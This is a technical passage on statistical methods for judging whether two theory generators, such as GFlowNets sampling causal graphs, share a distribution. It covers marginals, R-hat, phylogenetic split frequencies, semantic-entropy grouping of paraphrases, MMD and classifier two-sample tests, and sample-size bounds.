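| Single GFlowNet for graph and parameters | 0.018 (0.998) | 0.022 (0.998) | 0.019 (0.999) |
| Earlier GFlowNet with a separate method for parameters | 0.237 (0.816) | 0.284 (0.799) | 0.434 (0.738) |
| DiBS, a variational method | 0.312 (0.737) | 0.357 (0.710) | 0.504 (0.643) |
| Graph search on resampled data | 0.263 (0.635) | 0.302 (0.544) | 0.129 (0.955) |
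| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.357 (0.067) | 0.368 (0.045) | 0.341 (0.064) |

The single GFlowNet's errors are hardly larger than the sampling noise expected from 1,000 samples, which is 0.016 for a marginal near 0.5. A second version of this network in the same paper, with a more flexible distribution over the parameters, had an edge error of 0.019. The two versions' marginals are 0.018 and 0.019 from the same exact values, so they can be at most 0.037 from each other, and the two generators must nearly agree.

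The errors are more informative than the correlations, because a generator that halved every marginal would still have a perfect correlation. DiBS has a correlation of 0.643 for Markov blankets, but its error there is 0.504. Answering 0.5 every time would have done at least as well, since no marginal is more than 0.5 away from that. The graph search does well on Markov blankets but poorly on edges. It seems to have found which variables belong together but got the directions of the arrows wrong, probably because it treats equivalent graphs as interchangeable and the scoring rule in this test does not.

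Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, shows how much the training procedure can affect the result when the target stays fixed. He trained GFlowNets on five-variable problems with the trajectory balance loss and computed each network's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the exact posterior. The divergence was 0.277 when training used only graphs that the current network tended to build, and 0.0005 when it also used graphs from random exploration. The errors in the edge marginals also fell. Two laboratories could therefore use the same data, prior and loss and still get very different marginals because one of them explored less.

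These tests used only 100 data points per dataset. Deleu and colleagues attribute their method's difficulties with larger datasets to a more sharply peaked posterior, in which adding one arrow can change a graph's score drastically. Exact marginals aren't available for larger graphs, so researchers often measure how close the samples come to a reference graph instead. A collapsed generator can score well on that measure. On the protein data, samples from BCD Nets were on average 18.1 arrow changes away from the reference graph, against 22.9 for the GFlowNet, but the 1,000 BCD Nets samples contained only two distinct graphs. The marginals would have shown this, because with two graphs every arrow has a marginal of 0, 1 or one of two values in between.

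### R-hat

Statisticians had to compare independent samplers long before GFlowNets. A Markov chain gives samples from the posterior if it runs long enough, but nobody knows in advance how long that is. Users therefore start several chains at different points and check whether their results agree. In 1992 Gelman and Rubin proposed the R-hat (R̂) statistic for this check. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard version, which first cuts each chain in half so that the two halves will differ if the chain is still drifting.

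Take M half-chains with N draws each, and some number computed from every draw. Let W be the average variance within the half-chains and V the variance of their M means, with M − 1 in the denominator. Then

R̂ = √( ((N − 1)/N × W + V) / W )

For large N, R̂ is close to √(1 + V/W). It approaches 1 when the means agree and grows as they move apart. The same formula works for generators. Generators 1 and 3 had mean predictions of 2.0 and 2.9, so V is 0.9²/2 = 0.405. W is 1.045, which gives an R̂ of 1.18.

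For years, the usual threshold for R̂ was 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues found that R̂ could fall below 1.1 well before the chains had converged, and they recommend a threshold of 1.01, at least four chains, and an effective sample size above 400. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the chain's draws, which are correlated with their neighbours. A GFlowNet's samples are independent, so their effective sample size is n.

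R̂ is lenient when applied to a marginal. If one generator includes an arrow 45 per cent of the time and another 55 per cent, V is 0.005, W is 0.2475, and R̂ is only 1.01. With 35 and 65 per cent it is 1.09, which would have passed under the old threshold. More samples do not change this, because R̂ measures a gap relative to the spread of the posterior rather than to the standard error. That suited its original purpose of deciding whether running the chains for longer would narrow an estimate much. The marginals with their error bars are better for finding small differences between generators.

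R̂ can also miss differences between chains. Vehtari and colleagues simulated sets of four chains in which one had the same mean as the others but a third of their variance, as if it had failed to explore the extremes. The older R̂ stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version detects the faulty chain by replacing the draws with their ranks and also comparing how far the draws lie from the centre. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022) constructs a case that the improved version misses too. It proposes computing R̂ for the statement "the quantity is at most x" at every value of x and reporting the largest result. In effect, this compares the marginals of a family of hypotheses.

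The more recent *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for chains that propose each new sample without regard to the current one and then accept or reject it. It proves that, for high-dimensional problems of this kind, R̂ can have a high probability of falling below any fixed threshold above 1 even when the simulation is inaccurate.

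### Split frequencies on evolutionary trees

Evolutionary biologists have a closer equivalent of comparing marginals. Each branch of a family tree divides the species into two groups, a division called a split. A whole tree may never recur, but a split such as "these four lemurs against all the rest" can appear in thousands of sampled trees, and its frequency among them is its marginal.

The usual summary is the average standard deviation of split frequencies. As *Properties of Markov Chain Monte Carlo Performance across Many Empirical Alignments* describes it, one lists all the splits in the samples, computes how often each appears in each run, takes the standard deviation of these frequencies across runs, and averages over the splits:

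ASDSF = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Here s₁ is the standard deviation for the first split and K is the number of splits. Rare splits would lower the average, so biologists usually include only those with a frequency above 0.1. Whidden and Matsen include a split if its frequency exceeds 0.1 in at least one run.

The manual of MrBayes, a popular program for this work, calls a value below 0.01 a very good sign and says that 0.01 to 0.05 may be adequate for some purposes. Practice is often looser. *Robustness of Phylogenetic Inference to Model Misspecification Caused by Pairwise Epistasis* discarded chains only if the value exceeded 0.05 or R̂ exceeded 1.1, to avoid losing too many analyses. If each of two runs contributes 2,500 independent trees, sampling noise alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.01 for a split that appears in half the trees.

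An average can also hide a large disagreement. Suppose two runs agree on 198 of 200 splits, but the remaining two splits conflict and each run always includes a different one. Each of those two has a standard deviation of 0.71, yet the average over all 200 is 0.007, which passes the strict threshold. Reporting the largest gap beside the average would reveal the disagreement.

Reporting the largest gap does not help when every run misses the same peak. In one of Whidden and Matsen's datasets, which has 27 species, the posterior has two peaks, and the smaller holds about 20 per cent of the probability. Only two rearrangements separate the best trees of the two peaks, but the tree in between is so improbable that it appeared in none of their tests. With MrBayes's default settings, two of ten tests met the 0.01 threshold before either run had found the smaller peak. In those two tests, four splits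 appeared to have 95 to 99 per cent support, but the correct figure was 75 to 80 per cent.

Adding runs helped but did not solve the problem. MrBayes normally gives each run extra chains, which move more freely and help it cross between peaks. Without these, none of ten tests with two runs found both peaks, while nine of ten tests with eight runs did. In the tenth test, all eight runs stayed on the larger peak and reached the threshold after 740,000 steps, compared with an average of about 82 million. Every standard diagnostic looked excellent, including an R̂ of at most 1.001 for the split frequencies. In other tests, the ASDSF fell below the threshold and then rose sharply when one run found the other peak.

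Whidden and Matsen recommend at least three independent runs. The equivalent for generators would be to train at least three networks, which takes more compute because each needs its own full training. A Markov chain that keeps running may also eventually find a peak it has missed, whereas drawing more samples from a trained generator only measures its existing distribution more precisely.

Whether runs appear to disagree also depends on which features are compared. Brusselmans, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the importance of assessing topological convergence in Bayesian phylogenetic inference*, re-examined 1,000 trees from a study of 1,610 Ebola virus genomes. The trees turned out to come from three separate runs. These runs were clearly distinct when the distance between two trees was measured by counting the splits found in only one of them, but indistinguishable when trees were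 compared by the number of branching points between each pair of viruses. It remained unclear whether the runs had failed to converge or were only exploring slowly. A statistic based on split frequencies, meant to estimate how many independent trees the sample is equivalent to, also failed to detect the difference between runs.

The same paper describes a set of HIV trees that combined two runs. The runs looked alike in their trees' distances from a single reference tree, and separated only in a comparison of all pairs of trees.

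### When every marginal agrees

Comparing how often each hypothesis appears can miss a total difference between generators, even when those frequencies are known exactly. Suppose hypothesis A is that protein K acts on L, and hypothesis B is that L acts on M.

| | A and B | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generator 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each generator includes A half the time and B half the time, so both marginals agree exactly. As the number of samples grows, R̂ for either hypothesis approaches 1 and the average standard deviation of the frequencies approaches zero. Yet the generators have no theory in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and a single sample is enough to identify which generator produced it.

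The difference could matter a great deal to a laboratory that hopes to change M with a drug that acts on K. The drug works only if K acts on L and L acts on M, so generator 5 assigns the plan a 50% chance of success and generator 6 assigns it no chance. Single marginals are enough only when the answer is a sum of separate contributions from each hypothesis, such as the expected number of arrows in the graph.

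The path feature from K to M would reveal this difference because it is true only when both arrows are present. Its marginal is 0.5 for generator 5 and zero for generator 6. The Markov features would not reveal it, since K and M are outside each other's blankets in all four graphs.

A more general remedy is to also compare *pairwise marginals*, the probabilities that two hypotheses are true together. With only two hypotheses, A and B, the individual probabilities and the pairwise marginal determine the whole distribution. The probability of "A only" is P(A) − P(A and B), "B only" is calculated the same way, and "neither" is the remainder. With three hypotheses, different distributions can share the same individual probabilities and pairwise marginals. Suppose one generator produces, with equal probability, the four theories in which an even number of the hypotheses are true, and another does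 the same for the four theories with an odd number. Under both generators, each hypothesis has probability 0.5 and each pair has probability 0.25, but the probability that all three are true is zero for the first and 0.25 for the second. Similar examples exist for any number of hypotheses, so comparing joint probabilities for only up to a fixed number of hypotheses at a time cannot guarantee that two generators are the same.

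Dependence of this kind also occurs in real posteriors. Whidden and Matsen traced the peaks in two of their many-peaked posteriors to splits that depend on each other. They also tested a popular shortcut for estimating a tree's probability, which multiplies the frequencies with which each group of species divides in the way the tree shows. The shortcut assumes that once a group has divided, each half divides further independently of the other. On the 27-species dataset, it gave some highly improbable trees between the peaks a probability of more than one per cent each, and it underestimated the probabilities of trees in the smaller peak. It performed well on most datasets with a single peak, where the dependence was weaker.

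Higher orders involve many more combinations. The 110 possible arrows among eleven proteins form 5,995 pairs and 215,820 triples. The same samples can serve for all of them, and guarding against false alarms among the pairs raises the threshold only from 3.5 to about 4.5 standard errors, so detecting a gap of the same size takes roughly 60 per cent more samples. The rarity of combinations is a greater problem. If three independent hypotheses each have a marginal of 0.1, all three are true in one theory out of a thousand, and 20,000 samples will contain only about 20 examples.

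It is often more practical to choose combinations that some prediction depends on, as the path feature does, and to specify them before looking at the samples. This can miss a difference in a combination that nobody thought to check, so it helps to also use tests that compare whole distributions.

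## Deciding when two sampled theories count as the same

The theories W, X, Y and Z were labeled, so it was clear when two samples matched. A real generator produces a diagram, a formula or a piece of text, and somebody has to decide which outputs are the same theory before counting anything. Requiring every character to match is one possible rule, but usually a poor one. Computing marginals also requires a rule for deciding whether a hypothesis is true in a sampled theory.

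The rule assigns each theory to a group, and a generator's probability for a group is the sum of its probabilities for the theories in it. The earlier formulas then apply to groups instead of theories. This works only if, when A counts as the same as B and B as the same as C, A also counts as the same as C. Comparisons between causal graphs can meet this condition exactly, but comparisons between sentences meet it only roughly.

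### Graphs that observation cannot tell apart

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independencies, which are statements such as "once L is known, knowing K doesn't help predict M". Deleu describes a simple test for this that Verma and Pearl published in 1990. The graphs must connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a place where arrows from two variables meet at a third, with no arrow between the first two.

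With three variables connected in the order K, L, M, there are four ways to direct the arrows.

| Graph | Pattern in observational data | What responds if an experimenter sets L |
|---|---|---|
| K→L→M | K and M related, but unrelated once L is known | M |
| K←L→M | K and M related, but unrelated once L is known | K and M |
| K←L←M | K and M related, but unrelated once L is known | K |
| K→L←M | K and M unrelated, but related once L is known | Neither |

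The first three graphs form one equivalence class, and the fourth, which has a v-structure at L, forms another. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 classes, and the 29,281 graphs on five variables fall into 8,782.

The scoring rules in Deleu's experiments give equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood. With a uniform prior, a perfect generator therefore produces the first three graphs equally often, no matter how many observations it has. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) points out that several equivalence classes can also be plausible when data are scarce.

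Merging each class into one theory makes sense if the generators will only answer questions about passive observation, but it is a mistake if somebody plans to intervene. In Deleu's example, historical records are not enough to tell whether a barometer's reading causes the weather, but pushing the needle by hand shows that it doesn't, because the weather stays the same.

Whether observation can separate two graphs also depends on the equations researchers assume. Deleu notes that a single graph can be identified from data if each variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus random noise, or if the relations are linear and all noise terms have equal variance. Under those assumptions, merging a Markov equivalence class would combine theories that can be distinguished from the data.

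Some methods, including the one in *Causal structure learning with momentum* (2023), sample equivalence classes directly. Their output may not be comparable with a graph generator's, even after the graphs are grouped into classes, because the two may use different priors. On three variables, a uniform prior over graphs gives 24 per cent to the class in which every pair is directly connected, which contains 6 of the 25 graphs, while a uniform prior over classes gives it 9 per cent.

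### Formulas that differ only on paper

The formulas y = (x + 1)² and y = x² + 2x + 1 describe the same curve, which a computer algebra program can show by expanding the first. Comparing values also works, because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, so agreement at d + 1 points proves that they are the same. But Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether two expressions are equal when they can combine exponentials, sines and absolute values.

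Relabelling causes a similar problem. Suppose a theory models a signal as the sum of two decaying parts, a·e^(−bt) + c·e^(−dt). Swapping a with c and b with d changes the list of parameters but not the prediction. A theory with k interchangeable parts has k! such versions. Sorting the parts by decay rate before comparing theories removes the duplicates.

If the prior favours short theories, the two ways of writing the parabola have different posterior probabilities even though they fit the data equally well. Two generators trained towards this posterior should match in how often they produce each version, so a difference in these frequencies is a training error, though a harmless one for anyone who only wants predictions. When theories are written in natural language, the target may not specify the wording, in which case a difference in wording is not an error.

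### Paraphrases and semantic entropy

The Explainer in the 2026 Scientist AI design proposes statements in ordinary language, which can express one idea in many ways. Researchers have dealt with this problem when trying to tell whether a language model is unsure of its answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning rather than in wording, and called this measure *semantic entropy*.

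The method first samples several answers to the same question, typically ten. A second, smaller model then checks pairs of answers to see whether one implies (entails) the other. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. The check includes the question because "Paris" alone does not imply that Paris is the capital of France, but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Finally, the method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of these sums.

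In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94 nats, but most of that apparent uncertainty is about phrasing. The first two answers mean the same thing, and grouping them gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats.

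Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version of semantic entropy for models whose probabilities are unavailable. It uses the fraction of samples in each group, which is also the natural choice for comparing two generators from samples. They measured how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers by the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Over 30 combinations of tasks and models, this chance averaged 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

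### Errors and costs of grouping by entailment

Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of the entailment model's judgements by hand and found it right 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found an accuracy of about 94 per cent for language models that group short factual answers. Most of the errors in those audits were false splits, in which long-winded refusals to answer ended up in separate groups. Such splits make disagreement look larger than it is, while false merges have the opposite effect.

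Other checks were less favourable. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic groups with a human annotator's. On questions with several different answers, the entailment methods agreed with the human on about 85 per cent of pairs. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8 per cent were clearly wrong. Scientific theories are longer and more technical than trivia answers, so I would not expect these figures to hold for them.

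Formulas and code are harder still to compare. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), entailment put all the language-model-written programs for a task into a single group in over 80 per cent of cases for two of the three programming languages, while grouping programs by whether they do the same thing produced many more groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports a similar failure for structured commands to software. Semantic entropy scored 0.60 at detecting errors when it was based on entailment, against 0.75 when only identical commands counted as the same. That test covered one model, but the result fits the general point that equations need algebra or numerical checks rather than a judge of prose.

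Even a perfect judge would need to know how much detail matters. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model sometimes gave the year a television service launched and sometimes the exact date. The date implies the year, but the year does not imply the date, so the method split the answers and wrongly reported uncertainty. The same would happen with "K activates L" and "K activates L by adding a phosphate group". A biochemist might want to separate these theories, while a doctor might want to group them. *Calibrated?* (2026) accepts that several groupings can be valid, depending on phrasing and the level of abstraction.

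Sameness of meaning is also not always transitive, although *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists transitivity among the assumptions behind semantic entropy. A judge might accept "a rise of about 10 per cent" and "about 12 per cent" as equivalent, and also "about 12" and "about 14", but not "about 10" and "about 14". Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with the first member of a group, so the grouping depends on the order of the answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) lets a claim join a group if it matches any member, which can put all three in the same group, and then splits large groups in a separate step.

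False splits inflate semantic entropy, but McCabe and colleagues found that the discrete version underestimates it with ten samples, because some meanings never appear. They correct for this with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If n samples fall into k groups, f of which contain only one sample, the estimated number of groups is kn/(n − f). With ten samples, four groups and two singletons, the estimate is 40/8 = 5, which implies one unseen meaning. A false split can create a singleton and push this estimate too high.

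Ten answers make only 45 pairs, but a thousand theories from each of two generators make about two million, and each pair needs a check in both directions. Comparing each theory with one member of every existing group reduces this to at most 100,000 pairs if there are 50 groups. *What and Whose Knowledge?* checks each claim only against the most similar ones. Using the ten most similar, 2,000 theories would need 20,000 pairs, or 40,000 checks, but this could miss paraphrases that look very different.

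### Sharing the groups between two generators

Semantic entropy describes one generator at a time. If one generator always proposes that K activates L and another always proposes that K inhibits L, both have a semantic entropy of zero even though they contradict each other. To detect the contradiction, a researcher has to pool the samples from both generators, group them once, and count how many in each group came from each generator.

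*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers from several language models into one shared set of groups. In some of its runs, the input to the entailment judge was limited to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per pair of answers. That is enough for short answers, but it would cut off most of a several-paragraph theory. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) also uses shared groups, and computes the total variation distance between the distributions of answers from different models and prompts.

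Sharing the groups changes which errors matter. If two generators produce the same distribution of texts, any fixed rule for assigning texts to groups gives them the same distribution of groups. False splits then inflate the spread of both generators equally and create no difference between them. But separately trained generators may phrase the same theory differently, and a false split turns that difference into apparent disagreement about the science. The order of the samples should also be random, so that one generator's theories are not always the ones the judge compares the rest against.

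*Propaganda AI* (2025) uses entailment between models' answers to flag a model that disagrees with its peers. The paper repeats the analysis with other judges, reviews the suspicious cases manually, and finds no divergences caused by the grouping alone. The same checks would be sensible for theory generators. Farquhar and colleagues advise care when comparing very different models, although their method compares only samples from the same model.

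### Comparing what the theories predict

Another option is to compare what theories predict instead of how they are written. The researcher chooses a fixed list of experiments, works out what each sampled theory predicts for every one, and groups the theories whose predictions all match. Equal formulas then end up in the same group without any algebra, as do relabelled versions of the same theory.

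The list should include experiments that nobody has run yet, because plausible theories tend to agree about the data in hand. For example, y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both fit the measurements (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) perfectly. Comparing the theories only at those values of x would count them as the same, but at x = 3 the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 9. One experiment, setting L, is enough to separate all four causal graphs in the table.

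Predictions rarely match exactly, so the researcher must choose a tolerance, which brings back the problem of chained similarity. With a tolerance of 0.5, predictions of 1.0 and 1.4 match, as do 1.4 and 1.8, but 1.0 and 1.8 do not. Sorting predictions into fixed intervals avoids this but puts 0.99 and 1.01 into different groups if a boundary falls at 1. The precision of the planned measurement is a reasonable guide to the width of the tolerance or interval. Theories stated in ordinary language may also be too vague to give a prediction without further interpretation.

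Averaging the predictions for each experiment over all of a generator's theories and comparing the averages is simpler, but it loses information about which predictions go together. If each experiment tests a single arrow, generators 5 and 6 would have the same averages even though they have no theory in common.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared 80 runs of language models, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the distance between the probabilities they assigned to possible continuations of the same tasks. Quantised copies of one model, which store its weights with less precision, were 0.20 apart on average, and different models were 0.51 apart. Comparing overall accuracy would have missed many of the differences, because models far apart on this measure could still get similar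 scores.

### What merging does to a measured difference

Merging theories into groups can lower the total variation distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two generators but never raise it, which is a case of the *data-processing inequality*. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two generators assign to any set of theories. Any set of groups is also a set of theories, so grouping cannot produce a larger difference. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much information a sampled theory carries about which generator produced it. A theory determines its group, so the group cannot carry more of this information than the theory does.

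This rule does not hold for the excess mismatch rate from the four-theory example. If one generator produces W and X half the time each and another produces Y and Z half the time each, the excess is 0.5. Merging W with X and Y with Z raises the excess to 1. The total variation distance is 1 in both cases, so it is a safer measure for comparing different groupings.

Groups that are too coarse can hide a real difference. Suppose generators 7 and 8 sample the four graphs from the table as follows.

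| | K→L→M | K←L→M | K←L←M | K→L←M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Generator 8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance between the generators is 0.6. If we merge the first three graphs because they are Markov equivalent, both generators assign probability 0.9 to the merged class and 0.1 to the rest, so the distance is zero. But K affects M only in the first graph. A laboratory that wants to change M by acting on K would estimate its chance of success at 30 per cent using generator 7 and 90 per cent using generator 8.

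Groups that are too fine create the opposite error, because they can make a difference in wording look like a disagreement. In 60 per cent of their samples, generators 9 and 10 propose that K activates L, and in the other 40 per cent they propose that K inhibits L. The two generators differ only in how they phrase these theories.

| | "K activates L" | "L is activated by K" | "K inhibits L" | "L is inhibited by K" |
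|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 9 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Generator 10 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The total variation distance between the two generators is 0.8 when counting sentences and zero when counting meanings. If the judge merges the two sentences about inhibition but not the two about activation, the distance is still 0.48, so one missed paraphrase can make two generators that agree completely look very different.

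It is possible to keep both levels, because the divergence splits exactly:

divergence between theories = divergence between groups + information within groups

The last term is the information that a theory carries about its generator once its group is known. For generators 7 and 8, the divergence is 0.286 nats, all of it within groups. The same is true of generators 9 and 10, so the formula can't show whether the within-group divergence matters. Someone has to check how the theories inside a group differ. In one case they differ in the direction of an arrow, and in the other in a grammatical habit.

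Coarse groups also reduce the upward bias in the divergence estimated from real samples when theories rarely recur, which can reveal a moderate difference that the bias had hidden. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing which generator produced which sample, since putting all the theories into one group makes any difference disappear.

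## Testing whether two sets of samples share a distribution

An auditor may have only a few thousand sampled theories from each of two generators, with no access to either network's probabilities and no particular hypothesis to check. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. A two-sample test computes one number from both sets of theories that tends to be larger when the generators differ, then calculates how often a number at least that large would occur if the generators shared a distribution.

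### The permutation test

The permutation test does the second step for any choice of number. For example, if each generator supplies four theories, and the first produces only W while the second produces only Z, the test pools the eight theories, shuffles them and deals them into two new sets of four. If the generators share a distribution, which generator produced which theory makes no difference, so all 70 ways of dealing are equally likely. Only two of them separate the Ws from the Zs completely, so the probability of such a separation by chance, which is the p-value, is 2/70, or about 3 per cent. With three theories from each generator there are only 20 ways of dealing, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of 10 per cent.

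For larger samples, a computer tries about a thousand random shuffles and counts how many give a number at least as large as the one from the unshuffled samples. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior, which is useful when there are many peaks. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the false-alarm rate is exactly the one the user chose, because samples from a shared distribution are interchangeable. The samples must be independent, so shuffling the correlated states of a Markov chain would cause extra false alarms.

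### Maximum mean discrepancy

The number itself determines which differences the test can find. A popular choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two independent theories from one generator, y and y′ are two from the other, and E denotes an average. The kernel k scores how similar two theories are. If it gives 1 to identical theories and 0 to all others, MMD² is exactly twice the excess mismatch rate, or 0.18 for generators 1 and 3. Other kernels also give positive scores to theories that are similar but not identical, so the test can work even when no theory appears twice.

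To estimate MMD², the auditor averages the kernel over pairs of sampled theories. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased version, which leaves out pairs that match a sample with itself. Including them makes each generator's samples look more alike than they are, which inflates the estimate. In *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025), Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues found that this bias dominated the estimates at 20 to 40 graphs, the usual size of test sets for graph generators. Even without the self-pairs, the estimates varied too much at that size to rank generators reliably.

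For causal graphs, a natural kernel counts the possible arrows on which two graphs agree, either present in both or absent from both. But this kernel compares only the marginal probability of each arrow. Generator 5 included both of two arrows or neither, while generator 6 always included exactly one. Two draws agree on one of the two arrows on average, whether they come from the same generator or different ones, so MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

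The kernel 0.5ᵈ, where d is the number of arrows on which two graphs disagree, does better. Its average is 0.625 within each generator and 0.5 between them, which gives an MMD² of 0.25. This kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With a base near 0 instead of 0.5, the kernel is close to zero unless the graphs are identical. With a base near 1, the test mostly compares the marginal probabilities of single arrows.

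The Gaussian kernel, common for numerical data, has a width that plays the same role. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes a standard rule that sets the width to the median distance between all pairs of observations. This rule can work badly when a posterior has several peaks. With three or more peaks of equal size, most pairs lie in different peaks, so the median reflects the distance between peaks, and the kernel blurs differences in shape within each peak.

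Small missed modes are also hard for MMD to detect. Suppose one generator omits a peak with probability w and otherwise keeps the right proportions. Then

MMD² = w² × (MMD² between the missed peak and everything else)

When the rest of the posterior is varied, chance fluctuations in the estimate shrink roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of samples. A peak with 1 per cent of the probability therefore takes about a hundred times as many samples to detect as one with 10 per cent. Counting how often theories from the peak appear would take only about ten times as many, but the auditor would need to know where the peak is.

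An MMD value is also hard to interpret alone because it depends on the kernel. Krimmel and colleagues point out that MMD can rank generators under a fixed kernel but gives no absolute measure of their quality. In their experiments, kernels based on the number of connections at each node were poor at detecting swaps that rewired a graph without changing those numbers.

### Training a classifier to tell the generators apart

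*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) develops another approach, which is to train a classifier to guess which generator produced a theory. The auditor labels every theory with its source, trains the classifier on half of the theories and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the generators are identical, the expected accuracy is 50 per cent. With 1,000 held-out theories, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level.

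Unlike MMD, the classifier test gives a result on a fixed scale. The best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation distance)/2, so if a classifier's true accuracy is 65 per cent, the distance is at least 0.3. The classifier's probabilities also give a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For generators 1 and 3, an ideal classifier's log probability for the true source averages −0.597, and adding log 2 gives their divergence of 0.096 nats. A worse classifier gives a lower figure on average, provided it is scored on theories it was not trained on.

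Accuracy is a poor measure for rare theories. If one generator misses a peak with 1 per cent of the probability, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.5 per cent of the time, and detecting that half-point gain over chance at two standard errors takes 40,000 held-out theories. The classifier may still assign a probability near 1 to the correct generator for every theory from the missing peak. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses these probabilities. Up to a known constant, the classifier's odds equal the ratio of the two generators' probabilities for a theory, so a test based on them approximates the likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

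*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out another drawback, that the theories used for training cannot also be used for testing. This makes the method unsuitable for small samples, especially when there are many peaks, because the classifier needs several training examples from a peak before it can recognise it. The type of classifier also matters. One that adds up a separate score for each arrow cannot distinguish generators 5 and 6, while one that considers pairs of arrows distinguishes them perfectly.

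A classifier can also tell two generators apart by their writing style when their theories have the same distribution. Generators 9 and 10 proposed the same theories in the same proportions but differed in their use of the passive voice. A classifier given their sentences would identify the source 90 per cent of the time from grammar alone. Theories should therefore be put in a standard form before the test, and the auditor should read the ones classified with the highest confidence.

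Krimmel and colleagues built their measure on a classifier. They describe each graph in several ways, such as by its numbers of connections or its small substructures, and use cross-validation on the training half to choose the most informative description. They then score the held-out half. To test the measure, they tracked a graph generator during training, assuming it would steadily improve. On one dataset, the rank correlation between the measure and training time was 0.77, while the correlations for five versions of MMD ranged from −0.25 to 0.68. The measure stabilised at around 256 graphs per set.

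### How many samples it takes

Computer scientists have worked out how many samples any test needs in the worst case. For two unknown distributions over n outcomes, Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, showed that telling identical distributions from distributions at least e apart takes a number of samples of order

max(n^(2/3) / e^(4/3), n^(1/2) / e²)

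They also gave a test that achieves this. They define e as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance, but the factor of two changes only the constant in front. For the 29,281 causal graphs on five variables and e = 0.1, the first term is about 20,000 and the second about 17,000, so the test needs about 20,000 samples, up to a constant factor. Learning both distributions to the same accuracy would take on the order of n/e² samples, or about 3 million.

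The exponent 2/3 comes from distributions that combine common theories with a long tail of rare ones. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes pairs that agree on the common theories and differ only on the rare ones. A test that uses no information about the theories themselves can rely only on repeats. With about n^(2/3) samples, there are roughly n^(1/3) repeats among the rare theories, and the number of repeats among the common ones fluctuates by about as much. With fewer samples, the fluctuations hide the difference. A posterior with a few high peaks and many unlikely alternatives can have this shape.

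An actual posterior may need fewer samples than the worst case. If 50 graphs hold nearly all the probability, putting n = 50 in the formula gives about 700 samples. Structure can reduce the number even more. Suppose a theory consists of 20 arrows, each present or absent independently of the others. There are over a million such theories, and the general formula gives about 220,000 samples. But 20 marginals determine the whole distribution, so a test can compare those instead. *Testing Bayesian Networks* (Canonne, Kane and colleagues, 2016) proves that about √20/e² samples are enough, or 450 for e = 0.1, again up to a constant and provided that the marginals of one generator are not too close to 0 or 1.

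The saving requires knowing the structure. The same paper shows that if each arrow may depend on one other and the auditor does not know which, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of arrows rather than its square root. Arrows do depend on each other in real posteriors over causal graphs, since arrows in the same graph cannot form a loop.

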